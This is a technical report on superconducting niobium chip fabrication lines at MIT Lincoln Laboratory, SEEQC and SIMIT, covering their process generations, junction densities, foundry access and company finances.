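The planned prototype was small, with one 64-bit processor with a 10 GHz clock, two accelerators and about 268 million bytes of main memory. It still needed far more junctions on a chip than anyone had managed, and Holmes gives the lack of a capable commercial foundry as the reason for using Lincoln. D-Wave's private process printed finer lines at the time, 250 nanometres against Lincoln's 350, but had fewer niobium layers.

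Lincoln already had a niobium line, and IARPA paid to upgrade it. Holmes adds that the laboratory would transfer the technology elsewhere "as directed". The government, not MIT, therefore seems to have held the right to open a second source.

The superconducting line shares a building with a factory for 90-nanometre transistors. *A 150-nm Node of an Eight-Nb-layer Fully Planarized Process for Superconductor Electronics* (Tolpygo, Bolkhovsky and colleagues, 2020) reports that the two share lithography, polishing and measuring equipment, but that the superconducting line has its own tools for etching and for depositing metals and oxide. Using separate tools for these steps is one way to avoid the contamination that keeps niobium out of most silicon factories.

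In 2020 the line was starting about 1,000 superconducting wafers a year. Each 200-millimetre wafer holds up to 675 chips measuring 5 by 5 millimetres, compared with about 200 user chips on a wafer from Japan's Qufab. Some of Lincoln's wafers are used for process development and others carry larger chips, so its yearly output must be well below the maximum of 675,000 chips, but it is still a much bigger operation than Qufab.

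### The process generations

Over the 25 years to 2016, the number of junctions in the largest working circuits doubled about every four and a half years. Tolpygo calculated that C3 needed it to double every year, and Lincoln planned a new process almost annually to keep up. The table combines data from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Superconducting Integrated Circuits* (2020), the 2020 presentation on the 150-nanometre process, and Tolpygo, Mallek and colleagues' *Progress Toward Superconductor Electronics Fabrication Process With Planarized NbN and NbN/Nb Layers* (2023).

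| Process | Year | Niobium layers | Narrowest line (nm) | Critical current density (µA/µm²) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFQ4ee | 2014 | 8 | 500 | 100 | Twice as many niobium layers |
| SFQ5ee | 2015 | 8 | 350 | 100 | Compact inductors for power supply |
| SFQ6ee | 2016 | 9 | 350 | 100 | Smaller vias |
| SFQ5hs | 2017 | 8 | 350 | 200 | Higher critical current density |
| SC1 | 2018 | 8 | 250 | 100 or 600 | Junctions near the bottom |
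| SC2 | 2020 | 8 | 150 | 100, 200 or 600 | Finer lithography |
| SFQ7ee | In development | 8 | 250 | 600 | Compact inductors inside logic cells |

The first problem was wiring, because Lincoln's 2012 process had only four niobium layers. SFQ4ee had eight, all planarized. The smallest junction the design rules allowed was 700 nanometres across, and remained so through SFQ5hs.

Besides narrower lines, SFQ5ee introduced a film with three times the resistance per square, for the resistors that damp the junctions. By Tolpygo's formula, a 100-microampere junction needs a resistor of about 7 ohms, which takes three and a half squares of the old film but little more than one of the new. SFQ5ee also added a layer of resistors of a few thousandths of an ohm each, which designers can put into a superconducting loop so that unwanted flux leaks away instead of staying indefinitely.

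The third was a thin film of molybdenum nitride with high kinetic inductance. Most of the inductance in such a film comes from the inertia of the moving electrons, rather than from the surrounding magnetic field as in an ordinary wire, so a short strip can replace a long wire. Lincoln put this film at the bottom of the stack for circuits that receive their current through inductors. The original SFQ circuits received it through resistors, which waste power even when nothing is switching.

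SFQ6ee shrank the smallest vias from 500 to 350 nanometres, and SFQ5hs doubled the critical current density, so a junction of a given current could be half the area. In all these processes the junctions sat on top of six or seven patterned layers. Holmes lists three problems with this arrangement: stress in the oxide bowed the wafers by 60 to 70 micrometres, the junctions split the signal wiring into two groups, and critical currents varied about 1% more over patterned wires than over a plain ground plane. The next change, in SC1, moved the junctions down to just above one solid ground plane. The stress and the routing may have been the better reasons for this, because Tolpygo and colleagues measured thirty SFQ wafers in 2015 and found no significant increase in variation over patterned wires.

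SC1 and SC2 also put the damping resistor under the junction's base layer, so it can sit directly below the junction. At equal feature sizes, this makes a junction with its resistor up to 30% smaller than in SFQ6ee. SC2's most critical layers are patterned with a scanner from the Dutch company ASML that uses 193-nanometre light. The resist for this wavelength wears away quickly during etching, so the laboratory first transfers the pattern to a thin layer of oxide and uses that as the mask for the niobium. The resulting lines are 150 nanometres wide but behave as if they were about 50 nanometres narrower, probably because hydrogen gets in through their sides.

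The largest saving in area came from removing the damping resistor. *Developments Toward a 250-nm, Fully Planarized Fabrication Process With Ten Superconducting Layers* (2017) had identified the area of the resistor-damped junction as the main limit on integration. At a current density of 600 microamperes per square micrometre, the oxide barrier is so thin that current leaking through its defects damps the junction, which is then called self-shunted. Removing the resistor roughly doubled the density of Lincoln's test circuits. But the energy of each switch now heats the junction itself, and in *Planarized Fabrication Process With Two Layers of SIS Josephson Junctions* (2019), Tolpygo, Bolkhovsky and colleagues measured twice as much variation within a chip as for standard junctions.

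That 2019 paper describes a side branch, PSE2, with two junction layers and six niobium layers. The second junction layer can hold ordinary junctions or magnetic ones made with nickel. The magnetic junctions provide a fixed phase shift useful in memory and some logic cells.

C3 did not complete its roadmap. Holmes's 2019 copy of the roadmap is marked "Stopped here!" The last process listed, SFQ7ee, was due to reach designers in 2018 but was still in development in December 2025.

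### The 809,000-junction shift register

Lincoln's best-known circuits are shift registers that Vasili Semenov and Yuri Polyakov designed at Stony Brook University. *New AC-Powered SFQ Digital Circuits* (2014) describes the first ones, which were meant to find the circuit size at which the new process began to fail. The designers put registers of several lengths on a chip and found working examples of every length, up to 8,192 bits and about 33,000 junctions.

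The record came from a register with 202,280 cells of four junctions each, or about 809,000 junctions, on a chip one centimetre square. Semenov, Polyakov and Tolpygo (2017), in *AC-Biased Shift Registers as Fabrication Process Benchmark Circuits*, tested six such chips, of which one worked fully and five worked partly.

The testers use the register to measure how much its junctions vary. An alternating current moves every bit along the chain, with a positive pulse taking it halfway through a cell and a negative pulse taking it into the next. The testers write a single 1 into a chosen cell, change the strength of one pulse and check whether the 1 has moved exactly one place. They repeat this with stronger and weaker pulses to find the cell's operating range, then do the same for every other cell. From these ranges they calculated that the critical currents of junctions designed for 125 microamperes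 had a standard deviation of about 3 microamperes, or a little over 2%. The variation was no worse than in a register one-twelfth the size.

The register is good evidence that Lincoln can make hundreds of thousands of junctions, inductors, resistors and vias with few defects and little variation. Four of its cells had margins so far off that fabrication faults were the likely cause, which implies about five faults per million junctions. Golden and colleagues later tested more than 3 million junctions on smaller chips and put the rate at about one per million, a tenth of CRAVITY's. The first rate is based on four faults and the second on two, so the improvement is less certain than the rates suggest.

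The result is much weaker evidence about logic circuits. Semenov and colleagues point out that a shift register is a periodic structure with no "random" logic, the irregular mix of gates that makes up most of a processor. Each cell in the register passes its bit to one neighbour, whereas signals in a processor have to branch, travel different distances and arrive at the same gate within the right clock tick. Each branch needs a splitter circuit with three junctions. The register also needs only one cell design, which engineers can refine until it tolerates large errors.

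It can even hide faults that would make a computer unusable. In the register that Semenov and colleagues measured in full, data came out 62 clock ticks early because 62 cells were passing bits through without storing them. The number of faulty cells usually changed after the testers warmed and cooled the chip, which points to trapped magnetic flux. The fault was informative in a test circuit, but the testers call it unacceptable in a practical one.

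Memory is a separate problem. *Very Large Scale Integration of Josephson-Junction-Based Superconductor Random Access Memories* (2019) reports working memory cells at a density of about a million bits per square centimetre. At that density, C3's planned main memory of 2²⁸ bytes (about 2.1 billion bits) would cover some 2,150 square centimetres, or nearly seven whole wafers, not counting the circuits that find and read each bit. This helps explain why C3 also paid for research on magnetic memories, though Holmes lists many problems with them, and none had produced an equivalent of ordinary computer memory.

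### Measured densities and promised ones

Lincoln's junction density grew about tenfold between the 2017 register and the 2020 presentation. These are the figures for shift registers the laboratory actually made:

| Line width (nm) | Type of junction | Cell size (µm) | Junctions per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | With resistor | 20 × 15 | 1.33 million |
| 250 | With resistor | 12 × 8 | 4.16 million |
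| 250 | Self-shunted | 9 × 6 | 7.4 million |
| 150 | Self-shunted | 7 × 4 | 13 million |

All of these are densities of a repeated cell, so they do not mean that a chip with 13 million junctions exists. The second row comes from a working register with 365,000 junctions in less than 9 square millimetres. Junctions have become much denser since 2017, but the largest demonstrated circuit has not grown. The foundry's web page, *Superconducting Integrated Circuits*, still lists the 809,000-junction register as the record for SFQ circuits.

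The same web page projects that more layers, narrower lines and smaller vias could allow more than 20 million junctions per square centimetre. That is close to the limit of about 22 million that *Scalability of Superconductor Electronics* (2022) estimated at about the same time for circuits powered by alternating current. Each cell in these circuits needs a transformer, and transformers placed too close together interfere. The estimate is based on the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, a very low-power type of logic. The most ambitious figure, 100 million, is the target for SFQ7ee.

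### Why integration lags behind transistors

Tolpygo attributes the small scale of superconducting circuits to the fact that storing a bit as magnetic flux takes more room than storing it as electric charge. Supporters of the field have blamed immature fabrication, too little money and poor design tools, but Tolpygo argued in 2016 that the remedies would be trivial if those were the real causes. Earlier forecasts of a million junctions on a chip by 2005 and ten million by 2008 were not met.

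Superconducting circuits are hard to shrink because of the loop that holds each bit. The loop's inductance multiplied by the junction's critical current has to be close to one flux quantum. Circuits at 4 kelvin usually need at least 50 microamperes per junction to keep thermal errors rare, so the current cannot be reduced much, and the inductance cannot shrink either. Designers who lower the current to save energy need an even larger inductor. Transistors don't have this constraint, so each generation could be made smaller.

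The 2023 paper on SFQ7ee estimates the density of inductors on a chip. It takes the typical inductance as L = Φ₀/(πI), which is 6.6 picohenries for a junction of 100 microamperes. The length of wire needed is L divided by the wire's inductance per micrometre. Each inductor's area A is that length multiplied by the sum of the wire's width and a 0.25-micrometre gap, plus 0.36 square micrometres for a via. If half of the chip is usable for inductors, their density is n = 0.5/A.

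| Inductor | Length (µm) | Area with via (µm²) | Inductors per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium, 250 nm wide | 11.6 | 6.2 | 8 million |
| Niobium, 150 nm wide | 8.8 | 3.9 | 13 million |
| Niobium nitride, 250 nm wide, 100 nm thick | 0.53 | 0.62 | 80 million |

Each junction needs about one inductor, so these limits also apply to junctions. The second row matches Lincoln's densest register, where junctions take up only about 11% of each cell, while inductors and the power transformer fill around 70%. About 130 million self-shunted junctions would fit in a square centimetre on their own, so making them smaller would achieve very little.

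Interference between neighbouring niobium wires limits how far they can be shrunk. *Superconductor Electronics Fabrication Process with MoNx Kinetic Inductors and Self-Shunted Josephson Junctions* (2018) reports that this interference grows almost exponentially once widths and gaps fall below about 250 nanometres. The SFQ7ee process therefore moves kinetic inductors from the power supply into the logic cells and makes them from niobium nitride. But a transformer works through the magnetic field between two wires, and short kinetic inductors share very little of it. Lincoln therefore uses a double film of niobium nitride and niobium, patterned in two steps so that each inductor or transformer can use the material it needs.

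A 5-nanometre transistor process fits about 17 billion transistors into a square centimetre, 170 times the number of junctions that SFQ7ee is meant to fit. Tolpygo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that superconducting circuits were highly unlikely ever to reach a comparable density. They see a use for chips with 100 million junctions in signal processing, quantum computing and neuromorphic computing, in which circuits imitate nerve cells. They estimate that such a chip could hold over ten million artificial neurons.

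Holmes puts more weight on money. He remarks on a chart comparing SFQ circuits with silicon that exponential growth in money drives Moore's law. He also notes that design software was missing or inadequate, that no US university taught SFQ design, and that one designer compared the manual work to making lace. IARPA began a separate programme, SuperTools, in 2017 to build the software. *Development of Self-Shunted Josephson Junctions For a Ten-Superconductor-Layer Fabrication Process* (2023) still lists weak design tools among the causes of low integration.

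Both explanations fit part of the record. Steady government funding raised density tenfold in a few years, so money clearly matters. It did not produce larger working circuits, and better design tools would help most there. But funding cannot change the size of the flux quantum, and Tolpygo's argument about density looks sound for any circuit that stores bits as flux quanta. A superconducting AI chip would have far fewer switches than its silicon competitor, so it would have to win on speed or energy per junction.

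### The laboratory's work in 2025 and 2026

The line is still active, and recent papers from it deal with obstacles to larger circuits. In January 2025, Golden and colleagues, three of them at Lincoln and Semenov at Stony Brook, published their flux-trapping tests. They found that ground planes must be a minimum distance apart and that the moats in different planes must line up. Registers with moats offset by 15 micrometres failed in every cooldown. Both rules limit what designers can do with a taller stack, since neighbouring niobium layers in SFQ5ee are only 0.2 micrometres apart.

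Kapur and colleagues, all at Lincoln, published a study of moat shapes in 2026. They copied the moat patterns of the laboratory's largest circuits into plain niobium films and imaged the vortices with a diamond-based microscope. Slits 19.5 micrometres long and 0.3 micrometres wide, covering 1.9% of the film, prevented widespread trapping in fields up to about 16 microtesla. One pattern of 4-micrometre squares covered more than twice the area but prevented it only up to 4.3 microtesla. In weaker fields, a few vortices still stuck to defects, always in the same places, so cleaner niobium should also help.

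*Fabrication and Properties of NbN/NbNx/NbN and Nb/NbNx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (December 2025), by Tolpygo, Rastogi and four colleagues, all at Lincoln, reports on the search for a better self-shunted junction. In 2023 the group had considered its thin aluminium oxide junctions self-shunted enough to use without resistors, but the 2025 paper describes them as still underdamped. The candidate replacements had barriers of niobium nitride with extra nitrogen, 5 to 20 nanometres thick.

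Junctions with the thicker barriers needed no resistor, but their critical current density differed by about 34% between the centre and the edge of the wafer, compared with less than 10% for aluminium oxide. A one-nanometre difference in barrier thickness is enough to cause this variation. The deposition chamber was not designed for such films, so better equipment might help. A more basic difficulty is that thickening the barrier raises its resistance but reduces the critical current much faster, and fast, dense circuits need both to be high. SFQ7ee therefore still lacks a settled junction, and in 2025 and 2026 the laboratory was using SFQ5ee, a process from 2015, for its flux studies.

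Funding has moved from one security agency to another. IARPA paid for the SFQ processes, and DARPA supported the 150-nanometre work. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, since renamed under the Secretary of War, sponsored both the 2023 work on SFQ7ee and the 2025 paper.

### Who can get wafers

Lincoln calls its digital line a research foundry and a "Government Furnished Foundry". In US contracting, "government-furnished" describes something an agency supplies to its contractors. This suggests that the agency funding a design team's project would normally also pay to fabricate its wafers. Semenov and Polyakov's registers fit this pattern, since IARPA supported their work. The laboratory combines several teams' designs in multi-project runs and gives teams early access to new features while it is still refining them.

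The foundry's web page lists its processes and a contact, but no prices, deadlines or rules on who may apply. Qufab, by contrast, publishes a schedule and accepts foreign companies for research. A company without a US government sponsor has no comparable way to use Lincoln's foundry, and a foreign company would presumably find it even harder to get access.

Lincoln's government sponsors control access to its working chips far more tightly than knowledge of how to make them. Lincoln's papers, cleared for public release, give film thicknesses, gas flows, temperatures, etching powers and the names of the machines. Anyone building a rival line can start from these details, though they cannot replace experience.

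Access to Lincoln's fabrication is more open for qubit devices. The Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a research centre in Maryland with close ties to the NSA, started Lincoln's SQUILL Foundry as a small trial in 2021, and it became a multiyear programme in 2023. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes it as a service for US researchers that supports government-funded programmes. More than 30 groups from universities, companies and government laboratories send in their own designs, and one wafer can carry up to 110 designs with six copies of each. Users can also get qubits that Lincoln has already measured, to check their own test equipment before trying a new design.

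Moving the qubit process from 50-millimetre to 200-millimetre wafers gave SQUILL about 20 times as many chips per wafer and automated defect inspection. SQUILL's devices have contributed to more than 20 research manuscripts. SQUILL does not give users access to the eight-layer digital process, so a group that wanted to test a superconducting processor would still need a sponsor to use it.

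## HYPRES and SEEQC, the small commercial line in New York

A design team without a government sponsor can buy niobium wafers from a small plant in Elmsford, New York. HYPRES, a company founded in 1983 by members of IBM's cancelled project, developed the plant's line. In 2019 HYPRES transferred assets to a new company, SEEQC, which now runs the foundry and has 42 employees, according to Stock Analysis' *SeeQC, Inc. (SEQC)*.

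### What HYPRES sold

HYPRES looked for jobs that a small superconducting circuit could do better than silicon. Its best-known products were digital radio receivers, which turned signals of up to 20 GHz directly into numbers. Microwaves & RF's *Superconductor Process Promotes Higher Densities* (2013) reports that the company's converters ran at clock rates above 30 GHz with a spurious-free dynamic range of 100 decibels. This means the strongest false tone was ten billion times weaker than the signal, which helps a listener pick out a faint transmission amid strong interference.

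The company also sold voltage standards, which laboratories use for calibration. Because every junction pulse has the same area, a known pulse rate gives an exactly known voltage. At 10 billion pulses a second, one junction produces only about 21 microvolts, so useful standards connect thousands of junctions in series. HYPRES made chips with 23,000. Its largest digital circuits had only about 12,000, probably because logic is harder to get working than a long chain of identical parts.

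Defence probably provided a substantial share of HYPRES's income, though the figure is not publicly known. HYPRES sold its receivers for satellite communications and signals intelligence. Microwaves & RF's *Superconductors May Be Forgotten, But Not Gone* (2008) describes strong support from the Office of Naval Research for using the receivers and converters in military systems. Inknowvation's *Company Profile* of SEEQC calls HYPRES a longtime participant in the federal programme that funds research at small businesses. Some of its public contracts were civilian and very small, such as the $100,000 Department of Energy contract reported in FDAnews' *HYPRES Lands $100,000 DOE Contract to Develop Amplifier Chip for Medical Diagnostics* (2006).

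### From four niobium layers to six

For years HYPRES was limited to four niobium layers. Each added layer had to be thicker than the last, and the thicker films put more stress on the wafer. Richard Hitt, then chief executive, told Microwaves & RF that the company was running out of room for junctions.

The six-layer process of 2013 solved this with planarization. HYPRES adapted a Japanese technique of etching back the raised metal before polishing, because otherwise some patterns polish faster than others. The process needed one polishing step per layer, and each layer took about 20% less time than before. The two new layers went underneath the ground plane, so customers could keep most of their existing designs. HYPRES also bought a Canon stepper that could print 250-nanometre features.

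The company said the new process could make circuits with more than 75,000 junctions, six times as many as before. This figure was a claimed capacity rather than a count from a working chip. The company also planned to raise critical current density from 4.5 kiloamperes per square centimetre to 10, 20 or more. Stanford University received the first wafers in 2013.

A year later MIT Lincoln Laboratory had eight planarized layers. HYPRES was funding its process improvements through customer orders and small contracts, while an intelligence agency was paying for Lincoln's.

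### What a customer can order today

SEEQC makes circuits on 150-millimetre wafers with four, five, six or eight superconducting layers. Customers can choose a critical current density of 0.1, 1, 4.5 or 10 kiloamperes per square centimetre. The highest equals Lincoln's usual value, and the lowest is a tenth of the value in AIST's 1KP process. The commercial line has therefore caught up with Lincoln's standard process on layer count and current density, but not with Lincoln's 600-microampere junctions.

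Customers of the standard process can share a multi-project wafer. Those who want more chips, or don't want to wait for other designs, can pay for a dedicated wafer.

SEEQC makes sensors in a separate process. These include nanowire detectors, which register single photons, and transition-edge sensors, which are films held so close to their superconducting transition that a trace of heat changes their resistance. SEEQC also assembles multi-chip modules by bonding chips face to face with small metal bumps. It offers design help, simulation and cold testing, and quotes prices on request.

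The plant has made more than 5,000 chip designs, including those from the HYPRES years. SEEQC advertises circuits that survived 7,000 cycles of cooling and warming and did not change in five years of storage, so they no longer have the problems that ruined IBM's lead junctions. Its foundry page doesn't list a defect rate to compare with those of Lincoln and CRAVITY, though that is the number a customer with a large logic design would most want.

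The plant, which SEEQC finished renovating in 2022, is very small. Mid-Hudson News described it as 12,000 square feet (about 1,100 square metres) of combined foundry, product development and test space. A regional council recommended a $600,000 state grant for building work and machinery, and the New York Power Authority supplied 156 kilowatts of low-cost electricity. In return, SEEQC agreed to create 29 jobs in Elmsford and keep the nine it already had.

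SEEQC already had a process, some machines and people who knew how to use them, and a newcomer would have to start without these. The small size of the line suggests that floor space is not what keeps others out. Quantum Computing Report noted that SEEQC has also leased 13,635 square feet in nearby Hawthorne for design, testing and manufacturing, though the company's 2026 announcements still came from Elmsford.

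### Why SEEQC makes control chips for quantum computers

SEEQC's main business is electronics that control and read qubits. About 95% of its 2025 revenue came from quantum engineering and integration work, according to Quartr's *SeeQC (SEQC) investor relations material*, a summary of the company's stock-market filing. Its partners include NVIDIA, the UK's National Quantum Computing Centre and IBM.

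Qubit control is a far easier market for SFQ circuits than AI. Refrigeration uses up much of their energy advantage in an ordinary computer, but superconducting qubits need a refrigerator anyway. A control chip can also be small, without the millions of junctions or large memory that a competitive AI processor would probably need and that niobium fabrication lines have never been able to supply. And it competes with racks of room-temperature electronics rather than the best silicon processors. Those racks connect to the qubits through thousands of separate wires, each of which carries heat into the refrigerator, so adding qubits this way gets steadily harder.

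Heat limits the control chip too. *Quantum–Classical Interface Based on Single Flux Quantum Digital Logic* (2017) considers a junction of 100 microamperes that switches 5 billion times a second. Its power is the energy of one switch multiplied by the switching rate f:

P = I × Φ₀ × f = (10⁻⁴ A) × (2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ V·s) × (5 × 10⁹ s⁻¹) ≈ 10⁻⁹ W.

A thousand such junctions would give off a microwatt of heat, not counting losses in the power supply. That is negligible at room temperature but a noticeable load at 10 millikelvin, where refrigerators can remove very little heat.

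Switching also disturbs the qubits directly. It sends vibrations through the chip that break some of the electron pairs carrying the supercurrent into loose particles called quasiparticles, which spoil the qubits' states. This limited accuracy in the first SFQ control experiments. Liu, Ballard and colleagues (2023), in *Single Flux Quantum-Based Digital Control of Superconducting Qubits in a Multi-Chip Module*, reduced the problem by putting the SFQ circuits and the qubits on separate chips joined by indium bumps.

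The 2017 paper had already proposed this arrangement and pointed out that, with two chips, the digital and qubit manufacturing processes no longer have to be compatible. A digital line such as SEEQC's can therefore supply the control chip even if another plant makes better qubits.

### The integrated control chip of March 2026

SEEQC published its own version in *Nature Electronics* in March 2026. The preprint, *Quantum Computer Controlled by Superconducting Digital Electronics at Millikelvin Temperature* (2025), describes a chip 5 millimetres square with five qubits, four arranged around the fifth. SEEQC bonded this chip to a carrier chip 10 millimetres square, made in its own foundry, with a gap of 10 micrometres between the two. The control pulses cross the gap through the electric field rather than through the bumps that bond the chips.

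Each pulse gives the qubit a small push. When a train of pulses is timed to the qubit's oscillation, the pushes add up until the qubit has made the intended change of state. For the four outer qubits, a single pulse source feeds a demultiplexer, a set of switches that directs the train to the chosen qubit. This saves wiring, but qubits that share a source can't receive different pulse trains at the same time, so designers of a large machine would have to balance wiring against speed.

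*SEEQC Unveils Integrated Qubit Control Quantum Chip* (I-Connect007, 2026) reports that single-qubit operations at 10 millikelvin were more than 99.5% accurate, and the best exceeded 99.9%. The researchers detected no quasiparticle poisoning, and the circuits used nanowatts per qubit.

SEEQC calls this the first full quantum computing system with superconducting digital control at such temperatures. The claim depends on the word "system", because Liu and colleagues had already controlled qubits from a separate SFQ chip. The main advance is that several qubits shared one digital source without losing accuracy. Conventional high-speed lines still tuned the qubits' frequencies, and conventional equipment read out the results. Shu-Jen Han, SEEQC's chief technology officer, said the next steps are digital versions of both.

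The result has little direct bearing on AI hardware. It involved a few small control circuits, whereas a processor for neural networks would need far more logic and would run at 4 kelvin, where cooling is much easier.

### A second line in Taiwan

In December 2025 SEEQC announced that it would build another line with the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), Taiwan's main public institute for applied industrial research. It is to make only SEEQC's SFQ control chips. I-Connect007's *SEEQC Partners with ITRI to Build Advanced Superconducting Electronic Chip Manufacturing Line* (2025) describes a first phase of technology transfer and process development, with SEEQC's researchers advising throughout. ITRI will then send the finished chips to SEEQC's headquarters in the United States, where the company will join them to qubits and test them. SEEQC gave no opening date, wafer size or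 budget.

The New York plant will stay open. Han presented the Taiwanese line as a second source for customers, and SEEQC also expects lower operating costs. A month later the company added the electronics manufacturer Kinpo and National Taiwan University as partners. The Quantum Insider's *SEEQC Forms U.S.–Taiwan Partnerships for Quantum Computing Development* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese side is making a significant investment, while SEEQC's core architecture and intellectual property remain in the United States.

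Even if the patents and chip designs stay in the United States, a successful project will leave an institute outside the country knowing how to run an SFQ process that began in New York. To make these chips, ITRI must learn how to oxidise the barriers, polish the layers and keep critical currents on target, which took other lines years. Testing in the United States lets SEEQC control which chips reach its customers, but only the contract or export law could restrict how ITRI uses what it learns.

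The plan is also a rough test of how hard it is to copy a niobium line with the owner's help. ITRI has three decades of experience with advanced semiconductor processes, so slow progress there would be good evidence that the superconducting steps are the obstacle.

### Qubit wafers for NORDTECH

SEEQC's other large manufacturing project uses another organisation's wafers. In June 2026 SEEQC joined a four-year programme at the Northeast Regional Defense Technology Hub (NORDTECH), one of eight hubs that the US government funds to move microelectronics from laboratories into factories for defence purposes. The programme aims to make superconducting qubits from tantalum and tantalum nitride on 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced silicon factories use.

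SEEQC is a subcontractor to NY Creates, a semiconductor research organisation in Albany. According to NORDTECH (2026), SEEQC will build a system for testing many qubits at low temperature and report the results to the people making them. It will also develop a process design kit, a set of files describing what a particular line can make, for use in chip-design software, and help make the qubit designs compatible with its SFQ control chips. Its listed tasks do not include wafer fabrication. Other participants include Cornell, Princeton, the Air Force Research Laboratory and D-Wave's Quantum Circuits business.

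So this project does not add a digital line or move SEEQC's niobium process to 300-millimetre wafers. It does show that the company still receives defence money, now for quantum computing rather than for the radio receivers that HYPRES was funded to develop.

### Owners and money in 2026

Private investors own SEEQC. BlueYard Capital led the $6.8 million seed round when the company left HYPRES and remains a major shareholder, according to Quantum Computing Report. KANDO also lists M Ventures, the investment arm of the German company Merck, and two Swedish investors, EQT Ventures and FAM. *With $30M in new funding, SEEQC thinks chips are key* reports that the venture arm of the US defence contractor Booz Allen co-led a later $30 million round with NordicNinja, a Japanese-European fund.

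In January 2026 SEEQC agreed to merge with Allegro Merger Corp., a shell company, in a deal that valued SEEQC at about $1 billion. The Quantum Insider's *SEEQC to Go Public Through Merger With Allegro Merger Corp* (2026) reports that private investors were to invest $65 million. Allegro had returned its investors' money years earlier and held only $98 in cash at the end of 2025, according to Medici List's *Allegro Merger Corp*.

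SEEQC filed in June for a public offering on Nasdaq, at first alongside a planned merger with Allegro. The companies have since ended their merger agreement, and SEEQC no longer expects the private investment. It may still owe Allegro up to $2 million in expenses, plus shares worth $6 million under certain conditions. The listing was still pending in early December 2026.

The company needs the money. Quartr gives these results:

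| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| January to September 2026 | 2.8 | 14.3 |

SEEQC had $15 million in cash at the end of September, down $13 million in nine months. At that rate it would run out in about ten months, and management reported substantial doubt that the company could keep going for another year.

The foundry is unlikely to keep SEEQC in business. Only 5% of 2025 revenue, or about $200,000, came from fully commercial products. If that includes all outside wafer orders, as Quartr's description suggests, the foundry business earns far less than a fabrication line costs to run. Other chip designers can use the plant because investors and quantum contracts pay to keep it open. They could lose access without anyone setting out to exclude them, if SEEQC failed or a new owner wanted the whole line for its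 own chips.

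## The line at SIMIT in Shanghai and its American blacklisting

The Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology (SIMIT), a state research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has a digital niobium line. In May 2024 the US government put SIMIT on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. SIMIT had already had a standard SFQ process for about six years, so its case is a rough test of how export restrictions can affect an existing superconducting line.

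### The billion-yuan superconducting computer

SIMIT began setting up a fabrication platform in 2012, according to *中国超导电子学研究及应用进展* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a review of Chinese superconducting electronics partly written at SIMIT. The platform's first process had two metal layers and a critical current density of only 0.1 kiloamperes per square centimetre, which was enough for SQUIDs, sensors that measure very weak magnetic fields. SIMIT began work on an SFQ process in 2016 and produced its first standard one, Nb03, in 2018.

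By then the Academy wanted to build a whole computer. South China Morning Post's *Can China build a US$145 million superconducting computer* reported in 2018 that the Academy had launched a programme in November 2017 with a budget of up to one billion yuan (about $145 million), and hoped for a prototype as early as 2022. SIMIT's process papers credit an Academy "Strategic Priority" grant that is probably this programme, along with money from the Shanghai city government. The maximum budget was more than half the inflation-adjusted cost of IBM's cancelled project, though it had to pay for much more than fabrication.

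The programme's aims were close to those of the American agencies. Li Xiaowei of the State Key Laboratory of Computer Architecture told the newspaper that the main purpose was to cut the electricity future supercomputers would need. The machine was to be general-purpose, and Li mentioned finding large prime numbers, which matters for codebreaking, as one use. Whole processors, such as those made on Japan's CRAVITY line, run far slower than the 770 gigahertz or more that the newspaper reported for the planned processors. Li, Wang and colleagues give 770 GHz as the record for a single SFQ logic gate.

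Zheng Dongning, who led a thin-film group at the Academy's Institute of Physics, doubted the schedule. Zheng said that the United States and Japan had invested less money but over many more years, and that some of the remaining problems could take years to solve no matter how much was spent.

The prototype seems to have been late. In October 2023, Xiaoming Xie, who founded SIMIT's superconductivity team, gave a conference talk, published as Xie (2024), *Latest development on superconductive sensors, detectors and their applications at SIMIT*. The talk presented superconducting processors, including AI processors that imitate nerve cells, as technologies for future supercomputers and did not mention a finished machine. This is weak evidence by itself because the talk was mostly about sensors, but the circuits SIMIT had published by then were also far too small for a computer.

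The line occupies a 1,500-square-metre clean room, about twice the area of Japan's Qufab, and can process 4-inch and 6-inch wafers. Xie calls it China's first dedicated plant for large-scale superconducting circuits. It makes sensors and quantum circuits as well as digital circuits, and spin-off companies sell heart scanners, photon detectors and mineral prospecting services based on the institute's sensors. SIMIT would therefore have reasons to keep the clean room open even if the Academy lost interest in superconducting computers.

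### From Nb03 to Nb04

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the Nb03 process in *Development of Multi-Layer Fabrication Process for SFQ Large Scale Integrated Digital Circuits*. Ying and colleagues (2023), largely the same group, describe its successor, Nb04. Both processes use 4-inch wafers.

| | Nb03 | Nb04 |
|---|---|---|
| Niobium layers | 3 | 7 |
| Masks | 10 | 19 |
| Target critical current density (kA/cm²) | 6 | 15 |
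| Smallest junction (µm across) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Narrowest niobium line (µm) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Planarized | No | Yes |

In Nb03, a simple process, the operators make the resistors first, then the junctions, then one layer of wiring, and finally a ground plane on top. Nb04 keeps the resistors and junctions at the bottom but adds two layers for long-distance signals in the middle and a power layer at the top. After each niobium layer, the operators deposit 600 nanometres of oxide and polish it flat. They also put dummy shapes in the empty parts of the pattern so that the oxide polishes evenly.

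At the higher critical current density, a 100-microampere junction needs a diameter of about 0.9 micrometres instead of 1.5. Nb04's smallest permitted junction, 0.5 micrometres across, would carry only about 29 microamperes. Ordinary SFQ logic would have little use for junctions that small, because thermal noise usually sets a minimum of about 50 microamperes.

To raise the critical current density, the operators shortened the oxidation. Both processes oxidise the aluminium in argon with 15% oxygen at a pressure of 4 pascals, for 30 to 40 minutes in Nb03 and 10 to 20 in Nb04. SIMIT's measurements fit the formula

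J ∝ E^(−α),

where J is the critical current density and E is the oxygen exposure, meaning the partial pressure of oxygen multiplied by the time. For thick barriers with low current densities, α is about 0.46. For the thin barriers of Nb04 it is about 1.5, so halving the time multiplies J by 2^1.5, or 2.8. That is close to the planned increase from 6 to 15.

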